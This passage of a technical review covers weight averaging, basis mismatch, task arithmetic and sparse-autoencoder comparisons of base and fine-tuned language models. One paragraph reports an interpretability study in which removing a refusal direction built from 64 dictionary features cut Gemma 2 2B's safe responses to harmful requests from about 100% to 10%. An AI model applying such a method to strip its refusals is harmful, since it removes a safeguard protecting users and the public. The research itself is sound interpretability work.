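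Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. This measure detects bumps that a comparison with the two ends alone could miss. The models fell into two clusters, with little or no barrier on lines within a cluster and larger barriers on lines between clusters.

The clusters also behaved differently on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words may predict that it does. Twelve of the 100 models formed a cluster that made this mistake about nine times in ten. Juneja and colleagues found a similar split on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and a single outlier among 48 models on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether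 a sentence is grammatical.

| Fine-tuning task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | Reordered questions, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Sentences from new sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 (one model) |

The link between clusters and generalisation is clearest for MNLI. On QQP, the clusters differ at least as distinctly on the ordinary test as on the reordered questions, so the smaller cluster may simply contain slightly worse models.

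Juneja and colleagues tested whether basis mismatch causes these barriers by applying the neuron-matching methods of Git Re-Basin across training runs. The best match they found left every neuron in place. This is what the distance argument predicts for fine-tuning, and it suggests that the barriers separate models whose neurons already correspond. It isn't proof, because the matching methods can miss a better permutation, as the paper acknowledges. A permutation search also cannot detect the continuous changes inside attention heads that AdamW may allow.

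Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tested more directly whether the models share coordinates. They took the same MNLI models, picked the ten that scored best on HANS and the ten that scored worst, ran a sentence through the first layers of one, and passed the result into the remaining layers of another without fitting any map between the two. If the second model kept its information in different coordinates, its layers would receive a scrambled input and accuracy would collapse.

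Joining any two of the models early in the network barely reduced accuracy. Joining them after about three-quarters of the layers also barely reduced it when both models came from the same group, but reduced it significantly when they came from different groups. Models on opposite sides of a barrier therefore shared coordinates through most of the network.

Their late layers differed by more than a rotation, since CKA also distinguished the two groups there. There could still be some basis mismatch as well. Measuring it would require fitting a map between the late layers and checking how much accuracy the map restored. Brown and colleagues did not do this for these models. They assumed, based on earlier work, that fine-tunes of one checkpoint don't differ by symmetries.

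### How a blend can fail when the neurons correspond

A barrier without mismatch may seem odd, but averaging weights is not the same as averaging what the weights compute. Take one neuron with input weight a and output weight b, so that its contribution for a positive input is proportional to ab. If the weights are (a₁, b₁) in one sibling and (a₂, b₂) in the other, the contribution in their average is

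((a₁ + a₂)/2) · ((b₁ + b₂)/2) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)/2 − (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4.

The first term on the right is the average of the two fine-tuned models' contributions. The second is an error that averaging the weights introduces, even though the neuron is in the same position in both models.

Suppose a neuron in the checkpoint has weights (1, 3), and fine-tuning changes them to (1.1, 3.2) in one sibling and (0.9, 2.8) in the other. The siblings' neurons contribute 3.52 and 2.52, which average 3.02, while the blended neuron contributes 3.00. If both siblings moved ten times as far, to (2, 5) and (0, 1), the average would be 5, but the blend would still give 3. The error grows with the square of the gap, so a gap ten times as large raises it from 0.02 to 2. The error is negligible for light fine-tuning, but siblings that change the same neurons substantially in opposite ways can have a barrier between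 them even if their neurons stay in the same order. Nobody has shown that this is what happens in BERT.

### Why the language-model results disagree

BERT's shorter pretraining may be one reason for its barriers, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, had barriers of about the same size between individual models when Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with it. The RoBERTa models did not form clear clusters, however. Kwok and colleagues also found that more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

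The classifier head may matter more. It is the only part of these models that isn't pretrained, and gradients pass through it to reach the rest of the network. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head alone before fine-tuning everything, the convexity gaps between BERT models became much smaller. Gueta and colleagues fitted a new head to every blend, which would hide any barrier caused by averaging incompatible heads. This could explain why they found low loss between RoBERTa models where Juneja and colleagues found barriers, although the two groups also trained their models differently. Chat models normally keep their pretrained output layer, so they may avoid this source of barriers.

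Some studies may also have tested too few pairs to find a split. With 12 of 100 models in the smaller cluster, a random pair has a 21% chance of including one model from each cluster, so three random pairs would miss the split about half the time. Qin and colleagues ran each T5 experiment three times and reported the average. Their results show that connected fine-tunes are common but cannot rule out a minority like the one in BERT.

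### Wide networks that connect without matching neurons

The very wide image networks of Ito and colleagues are the opposite exception, since they averaged well without alignment. Adding two spare neurons to the earlier two-neuron network shows how this can happen.

Let model A compute f(x) = 3·relu(x) + relu(−x) with neurons 1 and 2, with all weights on neurons 3 and 4 equal to zero. Let model B compute the same function with neurons 3 and 4, with all weights on neurons 1 and 2 equal to zero. No position holds a working neuron in both models. Averaging the models halves every input weight and every output weight, so each pair of neurons contributes f/4. The averaged model therefore computes f/2, and doubling its output recovers f exactly.

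With only two neurons, the same average gave zero because the two models' neurons overlapped. Such overlap is easier to avoid in a wider network. In a real network with several layers, Ito and colleagues found that the averaged model's activations at layer ℓ were close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two models' activations. The activations shrink with depth, so they had to rescale the outputs, although this scale does not affect a classifier's top choice.

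This effect needs unusual conditions. It arose because only a small share of each network's neurons were strongly active, and these rarely overlapped between the networks. Strong weight decay helped produce that pattern. When Ito and colleagues reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned in both convolutional networks they tested. Even in the favourable setting, averaging lowered the widest ResNet-20's accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points.

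### Where on the line performance peaks

Two studies of fine-tuned models found that blends of two models could outperform both of them. For independently trained networks, the best blend can lie close to one of the original networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-20 networks from different random weights, aligned them in pairs by weight matching and measured accuracy along the line between them. For their widest networks, accuracy peaked about a tenth of the way from each end and fell towards the middle.

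The gains were small but consistent, averaging 0.05 to 0.18 percentage points depending on the network's width. They depended on the alignment, since average accuracy fell slightly at the same positions on the line between unaligned networks. Moving the same distance in a random direction made almost no difference, so disturbing the weights does not alone explain the gains.

Kiss and colleagues also tested whether the blend gained knowledge from the other network. When the blend corrected one of the nearer network's mistakes, the other network was hardly more likely to be right than an unrelated third network. The other network seems to provide a useful direction for adjusting the weights, but not specific answers.

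Weight matching uses no data, so the image results show that performance can peak near one end of the line without tuning the alignment to the test set. But those gains were tiny, while perplexity fell by about a quarter near one end of the aligned Pythia-6.9B line. Tuning to WikiText is still the more likely explanation for most of that drop.

### Barriers and basis mismatch are separate questions

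*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two usual ways to obtain LMC: sharing the early part of training, or aligning the networks afterwards. Both normally produce matching neurons, which is why people often treat LMC and a shared basis as the same thing. The exceptions above show that all four combinations of the two occur:

| Barrier | Basis | Example | Evidence about the basis |
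|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shared | Sweeney's two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Shuffling one copy's coordinates ruins the average |
| None | Mismatched | Very wide, independently trained image networks (Ito and colleagues) | Shuffling one network's neurons does little harm |
| Large | Mismatched | Two independently trained Pythia-1B models (Li and Shen) | Alignment lowers the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23 |
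| Large | Shared, as far as anyone has tested | BERT fine-tunes from different MNLI clusters (Juneja and colleagues) | Matching finds no reordering, and early layers are interchangeable |

Comparing neurons directly is sound for the Qwen and BERT pairs. In the BERT pair, it would correctly show large differences in the late layers, where the two models work differently. For the wide image networks and the Pythia models, most of the differences it showed would come from the coordinates.

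If there is no loss barrier between two models, averaging them is justified, at least for the data on which the loss was measured. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on LMC to blend the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of a language model. The blended models need to work, but the neurons in one version don't each need a counterpart in the other. Models along the line can behave differently even when the loss is flat. Between two BERT models that relied on word overlap, the loss on MNLI stayed low while the loss on HANS fell considerably towards the middle.

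A missing barrier is evidence about coordinates only when there is a control. One control is Sweeney's shuffling experiment. If the average of the Qwen fine-tunes had still worked after shuffling, its success would not have depended on matching neurons, but it failed. Independently trained networks of the same size are another control. In the ResNet-50 experiments, models trained from scratch had barriers between them at the same width, so the network was not wide enough to remove barriers between unrelated models. A shared basis is therefore the best explanation for the lack of a barrier between the fine-tuned models, though Neyshabur and colleagues did not test it directly.

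A barrier alone is not enough reason to align two fine-tunes. If the models have learned different strategies, a flexible alignment fitted to their activations could hide part of the real difference between them. The barrier also doesn't show which coordinates are mismatched. It could come entirely from the value coordinates inside the attention heads, in which case comparing the residual streams would still be valid.

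## What do model soups and task arithmetic show about shared coordinates?

Model soups average the weights of models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and the result usually works. Task arithmetic adds or subtracts the weight changes from fine-tuning, which can give a model new skills or remove old ones. Both methods combine weights position by position with no alignment, so they should fail if fine-tuning had rearranged the neurons. The same arithmetic fails between separately pretrained models. A successful merge is therefore good evidence that models share coordinates, but a failed merge is much weaker evidence that they don't, because interference between tasks can also make a merge fail.

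### Averaging many fine-tunes

A model soup averages k sibling fine-tunes weight by weight:

θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) / k.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, which OpenAI had pretrained to match images with captions, on ImageNet 72 times with random choices of learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and image distortions. Their uniform soup averages all 72 models, and their greedy soup averages five. To build the greedy soup, they started with the model that scored best on held-out images, tried adding the others in order of accuracy, and kept each one only if the average got no worse.

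| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fine-tune | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble (runs every model, averages the outputs) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The uniform soup is better evidence about shared coordinates than the greedy soup, although the greedy soup is the better model. Greedy selection drops any model that averages badly, so its success is little evidence about the 67 models it left out. The uniform soup averages all 72 models and still comes within half a point of the best single model on ImageNet. That would be hard to explain if many of the 72 had their neurons in a different order. A few such models could go unnoticed, since each contributes only 1/72 of the average.

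Some pairs of models had an error barrier between them, mainly when the learning rate was high. Models trained at the highest rate, 10⁻⁴, ended up far from the checkpoint, and the greedy procedure often excluded them.

Soups helped less with text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of BERT and 32 of T5 on each of four classification tasks. The greedy T5 soups slightly beat the best single model on every task. The BERT soups gained 0.7 points on one task, 0.5 on another and nothing on the other two. The greedy procedure gives a gain of exactly zero when it rejects every average and keeps only the best model. The zero gains may therefore be another sign of the barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between BERT fine-tunes.

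### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to the checkpoint's weights θ₀:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) built models with weights θ₀ + λτ_new, choosing the scale λ on held-out data. Setting τ_new = τ₁ + τ₂ should combine two skills, and τ_new = −τ should remove one. A soup of k siblings is a special case, because its weights equal θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τ_k)/k.

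"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Adding the task vectors for two tasks gave a single model that kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tunes, averaged over all pairs. Adding all eight kept 91.2% in the best case.

For subtraction, they removed one task at a time and measured accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, which served as a control. These are the averages for the largest CLIP model they tested:

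| Edit | Accuracy on the removed task | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Use a random vector of the same size in each layer | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Train to increase the loss on the task | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but barely affected the task, so the task vector's direction matters, not just its size. Ilharco and colleagues found a similar result in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector instead left both toxicity and perplexity unchanged.

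### What mismatched neurons would do

If neuron 17 in one sibling had the same function as neuron 902 in the other, averaging their weights would blend unrelated neurons, as it did after Sweeney's shuffle.

Task vectors would fail even more badly. If fine-tuning had also applied a reordering P, the measured task vector would be

P(θ₀ + τ) − θ₀ = Pτ + (Pθ₀ − θ₀).

The first term is the real change, assigned to the wrong neurons. The second is the shuffle itself, which is usually much larger.

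The two-neuron network shows how neuron order affects task arithmetic. Its checkpoint has neurons (1, 3) and (−1, 1), so it outputs 3 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. Fine-tuning to (1.1, 3.2) and (−0.9, 0.9) changes these outputs to 3.52 and 0.81. Subtracting the task vector from the checkpoint gives outputs of 2.52 and 1.21, so each output moves the opposite way by a similar amount. Listing the fine-tuned neurons in the other order leaves the fine-tuned model's behaviour unchanged but changes the task vector. Subtracting this new vector from the checkpoint gives neurons (2.9, 5.1) and (−3.1, −1.2), with outputs of 14.79 and −3.72, far from the checkpoint's 3 and 1.

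Subtracting a task vector requires a fine-tuned model to be compatible only with its checkpoint, while adding task vectors together also requires the fine-tuned models to be compatible with each other. Both worked in CLIP, which suggests that most of the neurons important to these tasks stayed in place, though neither result guarantees that any particular neuron did.

### Activations inside a merged model

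Accuracy reduces a whole network to one number. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, instead examined merged models layer by layer. They found that when two models A and B come from the same checkpoint, the activations of their blend are close to a blend of their activations, even if the two were fine-tuned on different tasks. Writing h_ℓ for the activations at layer ℓ,

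h_ℓ(αA + (1 − α)B) ≈ αh_ℓ(A) + (1 − α)h_ℓ(B).

Zhou and colleagues call this cross-task linearity. For each input, they compared the two sides in direction and length. They also confirmed that A and B had clearly different activations, since the relation would be trivial otherwise. The relation held for small image networks and for the CLIP and T5 fine-tunes that Wortsman, Ilharco and their colleagues had released.

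If one model's neurons were swapped, averaging the weights would no longer match averaging the activations. At x = 2, the two orderings of the two-neuron network have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1), but the network with averaged weights has activations (0, 0).

The length check also helps exclude the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues, which average well without matching neurons. Their merged activations point in the same direction as the average but shrink with depth, to about a sixteenth of the average's length at the fifth layer. Zhou and colleagues found length ratios close to 1. The check can fail, however, because normalisation layers can restore lost length.

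Cross-task linearity also explains why subtraction works. The checkpoint lies halfway between θ₀ + λτ and θ₀ − λτ, so its activations should be roughly the average of theirs. Rearranged, this gives

h_ℓ(θ₀ − λτ) ≈ h_ℓ(θ₀) − [h_ℓ(θ₀ + λτ) − h_ℓ(θ₀)].

Subtracting the task vector therefore removes from the activations roughly what fine-tuning added to them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the coordinates more directly. They averaged the activations of two fine-tuned image models at the ninth block and passed the result into the remaining layers of the original checkpoint, without fitting any map in between. The combined network performed well on both tasks. When they passed in the activations of only one fine-tuned model, the network could do only that model's task. The checkpoint's later layers could evidently use both models' activations without alignment.

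Pretraining seems to produce this linearity. In a small ResNet, the approximation improved with more pretraining, while the length of fine-tuning mattered less. It was also better when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

### Merges that fail because tasks interfere

Sharing coordinates is not enough for task arithmetic to work. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, point out that each task vector must also leave the other tasks alone. Ideally, for an input x that belongs to task t,

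f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t),

and for an input that belongs to none of the tasks, the output should be the same as the checkpoint's. They call this property weight disentanglement.

Task vectors from two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can conflict even when the models' neurons are aligned. Suppose the checkpoint has a neuron with weights (1, 3), which one task changes to (1.1, 3.2) and another to (0.9, 2.8). Adding both task vectors to the checkpoint leaves the neuron at (1, 3), so the merged model loses the change that each task required. Reordering the neurons would not help because they already correspond.

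Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned a linearised version of CLIP,

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

whose output changes in proportion to the weights. This is the "tangent space" of the title. They added the task vectors for all eight image tasks and compared the merged models with separate fine-tunes of the same kind:

| CLIP model | Accuracy kept, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy kept, linearised fine-tuning |
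|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 88.8% | 93.5% |

The linearised model computes everything from the checkpoint's gradients, so its neurons cannot change places. The smallest model still lost about 15% of its accuracy when merged, and basis mismatch can't explain that loss. Merging ordinary fine-tunes reduces accuracy more, but the table doesn't show whether mismatch causes any of the extra loss.

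Task arithmetic doesn't depend on fine-tuning being a tiny, linear adjustment, although it tends to work better after short runs with low learning rates. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP was not close to linear. When they put the ordinary task vectors into the linearised model, the accuracy of the eight-task merge on ViT-B/32 fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. They also found no disentanglement in randomly initialised networks, so it too appears to come from pretraining.

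*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, treats addition as relying on task vectors that occupy nearly perpendicular parts of weight space. Ilharco and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors in CLIP. That alone is not evidence of shared coordinates, since two unrelated vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The vectors for two digit-recognition tasks and for traffic signs, which also involve reading digits, overlapped the most. This overlap is better evidence, because it would have been hidden if the models' neurons had been scrambled.

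### Moving a task vector to a separately pretrained model

If task arithmetic depends on a shared starting point, a task vector from one pretrained model should not work in another. Several groups have tested this by fine-tuning a model A and adding its task vector τ_A to a separately pretrained model B with the same architecture.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, used two CLIP models, A and B, pretrained on different image collections. Adding A's task vector τ_A to B at full strength, without alignment, lowered B's accuracy on all four tasks by 0.2 to 22 points. Their method, TransFusion, finds a permutation π that aligns A with B and applies it to the task vector, giving θ_B + απ(τ_A). It pairs attention heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the coordinates inside a head, and then reorders the coordinates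 within each pair. Adding the permuted vector raised B's accuracy by 0.2 to 5 points, with no data and no training. This avoided the loss but gave only a small part of the improvement that fine-tuning provides, since B started below 50% on all four tasks and fine-tuned models scored above 95% on three of them.

One reason is that permutations poorly describe how two pretrained models are related. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (Chijiwa, 2023) compared the weight updates of networks trained on the same data from different starting points. A permutation made the updates similar in wide two-layer networks but only weakly similar in modern architectures, even when Chijiwa fitted it to both training runs.

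Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, took a different approach called GradFix. They compute the gradient g of B's loss on a few labelled examples and keep entry i of the task vector only if

sign(τ_A,i) = sign(−g_i),

meaning that the entry would lower B's loss. With one example per class, average accuracy on five image tasks rose from 54.4% to 64.5%. Plain addition reached only 54.8%, even with its scale tuned on validation data. The gap was similar for language: moving task vectors from T5 to its instruction-tuned relative FLAN-T5 gave 42.1% with plain addition and 58.5% with GradFix, against 43.5% for the unmodified target.

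GradFix improves the result without matching neurons between the two models, and most of its gain seems to come from B's own gradient. One variant kept only the sizes of A's weight changes and took every sign from B's gradient. It scored 64.2%, almost the same as the full method. A's signs apparently added little, as expected if the two models' coordinates are unrelated.

The clearest evidence of basis mismatch comes from *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which compared the activations of two CLIP models with the same architecture. CKA was high, so the models organised images in similar ways, but the cosine similarity between their raw activations was very low. Fitting a rotation raised the cosine similarity substantially.

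Their method, BiCo, rotates the task vector on two sides. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a layer's weights by a multiple of gᵀx, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. The accumulated task vector therefore has one side in the input's coordinates and the other in the output's. If R_in and R_out rotate A's coordinates into B's, the translated vector is

τ_B = R_outᵀ · τ_A · R_in.

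Son and colleagues estimate R_in from activations and R_out from gradients on a small set of labelled examples, without training B. They compared the methods on eight image tasks:

| Model B after the edit | Labelled examples per class | Average accuracy | Share of the gain from fine-tuning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 62.2% | 0% |
| Plain addition | none | 54.2% | −26% |
| TransFusion | none | 63.7% | 5% |
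| GradFix | 5 | 70.8% | 28% |
| BiCo | 5 | 80.0% | 58% |
| B fine-tuned directly | full training set | 92.9% | 100% |

Both rotations are needed. In a separate test with 100 examples, rotating only the input side gave 61.2%, slightly worse than leaving B alone. Rotating only the output side gave 70.5%, and rotating both gave 79.7%.

Much of the failure of plain addition therefore comes from mismatched coordinates, although B's labelled gradients may contribute some of BiCo's gain. The remaining gap could come from imperfect rotations or from B needing a different change to learn the same task. Sibling fine-tunes have the same architecture and are no more alike in size or shape than these pairs, but they also share a checkpoint, and they need no such alignment. Successive versions of one model are an intermediate case because they share part of their training.

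*From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method, which transfers activation shifts instead of weights. It measures how fine-tuning shifts A's residual stream, rotates that shift into B's coordinates, and solves for a weight change in B that reproduces it. Rotating A's hidden coordinates beforehand would change its task vector, but the fitted rotation would cancel the effect on the activation shift. The method also works between models of different sizes. Transferring from a 12-layer to a 24-layer CLIP model raised average accuracy from 73.9% to 84.5%, compared with 77.1% for BiCo. The method still has to fit a rotation for every pair of matched layers.

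### Merging current language models

Most of these experiments used image models or small text classifiers. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested four newer base models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each, they collected 12 public fine-tunes with varied and sometimes conflicting purposes. They merged random subsets with six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. They used no neuron alignment because the fine-tunes in each merge shared a base.

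Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one that reliably beat the base model. On Llama-3.2-3B, Hitit and colleagues found that it beat the base in 20% of their merges of two fine-tunes, 80% of their merges of four and all of their merges of six or more. For three of the four base models, merges of at least four fine-tunes also reliably beat the best single fine-tune, though the gains were small.

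Coordinate mismatch is a poor explanation for the pairs that failed. Merging more of the same 12 fine-tunes improved the results, whereas adding more scrambled task vectors should have worsened them. The weak results of the more elaborate methods don't indicate mismatch either. TIES-Merging, for example, discards small or conflicting weight changes, and in this study it also averaged the rest and multiplied the average by 0.1. Its merged models therefore stayed close to the base in both weights and scores.

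*System 1&2 Synergy* tested a more closely related pair, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking version writes out long reasoning before it answers. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* reports these averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Weight on the Thinking model | Accuracy | Length of answers, relative to Thinking | Answers with a thinking phase |
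|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 78.4% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 100% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 88.2% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rises steadily up to a weight of 0.7, where the blend beats both models. The thinking phase appears much more suddenly, between weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The way a model reaches its answers can therefore change sharply even when its accuracy changes smoothly.

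The weights of these two models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, which is strong evidence that the models share a basis. At that similarity, two weight vectors of equal length are at most 0.14 times their length apart, while unrelated vectors would be about 1.41 times their length apart. Reordering most of the neurons would therefore have left a much larger gap.

The results were more mixed for a second pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. An equal blend scored 91.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, beating both models. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, it scored 20%, no better than the weaker model and well below the stronger one's 43%. If the two models' neurons had been in different orders, the GSM8K score would have dropped too, so interference between the models' skills is a more likely cause of the low AIME score.

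## Do features stay in the same directions after fine-tuning?

Features keep the same directions in most of the model pairs that researchers have tested. A dictionary of features learned from a base model usually still describes the fine-tuned model well. When researchers learn separate directions for the two models, nearly all the shared features point the same way in both. Fine-tuning mostly changes which features are active, and on which inputs. The clearest exception is the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base model's dictionary failed on the chat model. Nobody has shown whether a change of coordinates caused that failure.

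These tests are finer than merging, because a merged model can still score well when a small share of its features have moved.

### How sparse autoencoders and crosscoders work

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than the residual stream has coordinates. They can do this by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of those directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of such directions from a model's activations. For an activation h, it computes a strength fᵢ for each feature i, then rebuilds h from the features that are active:

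fᵢ = relu(eᵢ·h + tᵢ),  ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The vector eᵢ detects the feature, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and tᵢ and c are learned offsets. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token. BatchTopK sets the same limit on average over a batch of tokens.

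A dictionary only works in the coordinates it was trained on. Suppose it has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no offsets. It encodes the activation (3, 0) as feature 1 with strength 3. If the model's two coordinates swap, the same content becomes (0, 3) and the dictionary encodes it as feature 2. If the first coordinate changes sign, the activation becomes (−3, 0), no feature is active and the reconstruction is zero. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases if its other weights change to match.

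Crosscoders avoid this problem. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them as SAEs that read activations from several layers or models at once. For two models A and B, the crosscoder computes one strength fᵢ from both activations but learns two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. Its loss is

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

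Suppose we rotate model B's activations by G. If we also rotate B's detectors and directions by G, every fᵢ stays the same, and so does the loss, because rotations preserve lengths. The crosscoder can therefore fit the rotated pair exactly as well as the original pair. Only the angle between dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ changes, so their cosine similarity shows whether the models share coordinates. For unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity would typically be about 0.03 in size.

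| Method | Needs a shared basis? | Result if one model's coordinates were rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting activations | yes | large differences on every input |
| Applying the base model's SAE to the fine-tuned model | yes | poor reconstruction |
| Fine-tuning one dictionary from stage to stage | yes | nearly every feature turns |
| Crosscoder | no | same features, but paired directions disagree |

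Crosscoders also suit comparisons across pretraining checkpoints, where, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) notes, separately trained SAEs rule out a direct comparison of features.

### Using a base model's dictionary on its chat model

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual streams of three base models and, separately, on those of their chat versions. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers and measured the loss on ordinary text:

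| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active features per token | Loss (with no SAE) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | chat model | 101 | 1.78 (1.70) | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base model | 126 | 1.80 (1.70) | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | chat model | 27 | 3.42 (2.99) | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | base model | 18 | 3.23 (2.99) | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | chat model | 60 | 3.19 (3.13) | 79.1% |
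| Gemma v1 2B IT | base model | 219 | 10.12 (3.13) | −1,499% |

For Mistral, the base SAE does almost as well as the chat model's own SAE by loss, but explains 8 points less of the variance. It evidently keeps most of what the later layers need to predict text and misses some of what fine-tuning changed. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10.37, so a dictionary in unrelated coordinates would probably have done much worse than 1.80. The losses were also close on the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions, at 0.49 with the base SAE and 0.46 with the chat SAE.

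These figures leave out activations with unusually large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the start-of-text token and, in Mistral, from line breaks. With them included, the base SAE's explained variance on Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, though the loss rose only to 1.84. So even for Mistral, the base SAE can describe a few tokens badly. Training it on 5 million more tokens from the chat model raised the explained variance to 65.4%, compared with 69.4% for the chat SAE, which was trained on 800 million tokens.

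The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B. An explained variance of −1,499% means that the squared error was about 16 times the variance the SAE was supposed to explain. The reverse transfer was even worse, with nearly 7,000 features active per token and a loss of 98. The researchers attributed the failure to the chat model's weights, which they found were unusually far from the base model's. But a large distance could mean that the same content had moved to new coordinates, that the content itself had changed, or both.

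Fitting a rotation would help tell these apart. One could find the rotation that best maps the chat model's activations to the base model's on one set of texts, apply it to the chat model's activations on new texts, and run the base SAE on the result. If the explained variance rose to nearly 79%, the failure would be a basis mismatch. If most of the error remained, fine-tuning would have changed more than the coordinates. The test would first have to correct for differences in average activation and overall scale, since either could cause a large error without any rotation.

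The failure does not extend to later Gemma models. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat transcripts while keeping the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3%. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from unfamiliar text, which aligning the models would not fix.

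### Small changes in activations, large changes in features

A base SAE can reconstruct chat activations well even when different features are active in the two models. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The base SAE's reconstructions were still closer to the chat activations than the base activations were. They call this feature drift, meaning that the directions remain useful but fine-tuning changes when the model uses them.

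Their refusal experiment tests whether the directions keep their function. In Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined their directions to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this combined direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a combination of 64 features chosen by their response in the base model cut it only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five features. The chat model seems to refuse by using directions already in the base dictionary, on inputs that did not strongly activate them before fine-tuning.

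Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found an even larger gap between activations and features. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B IT on separate tasks, and compared each copy with the original, both directly and through an SAE trained on the original. These are the cosine similarities at the end of training, with the largest of three dictionaries:

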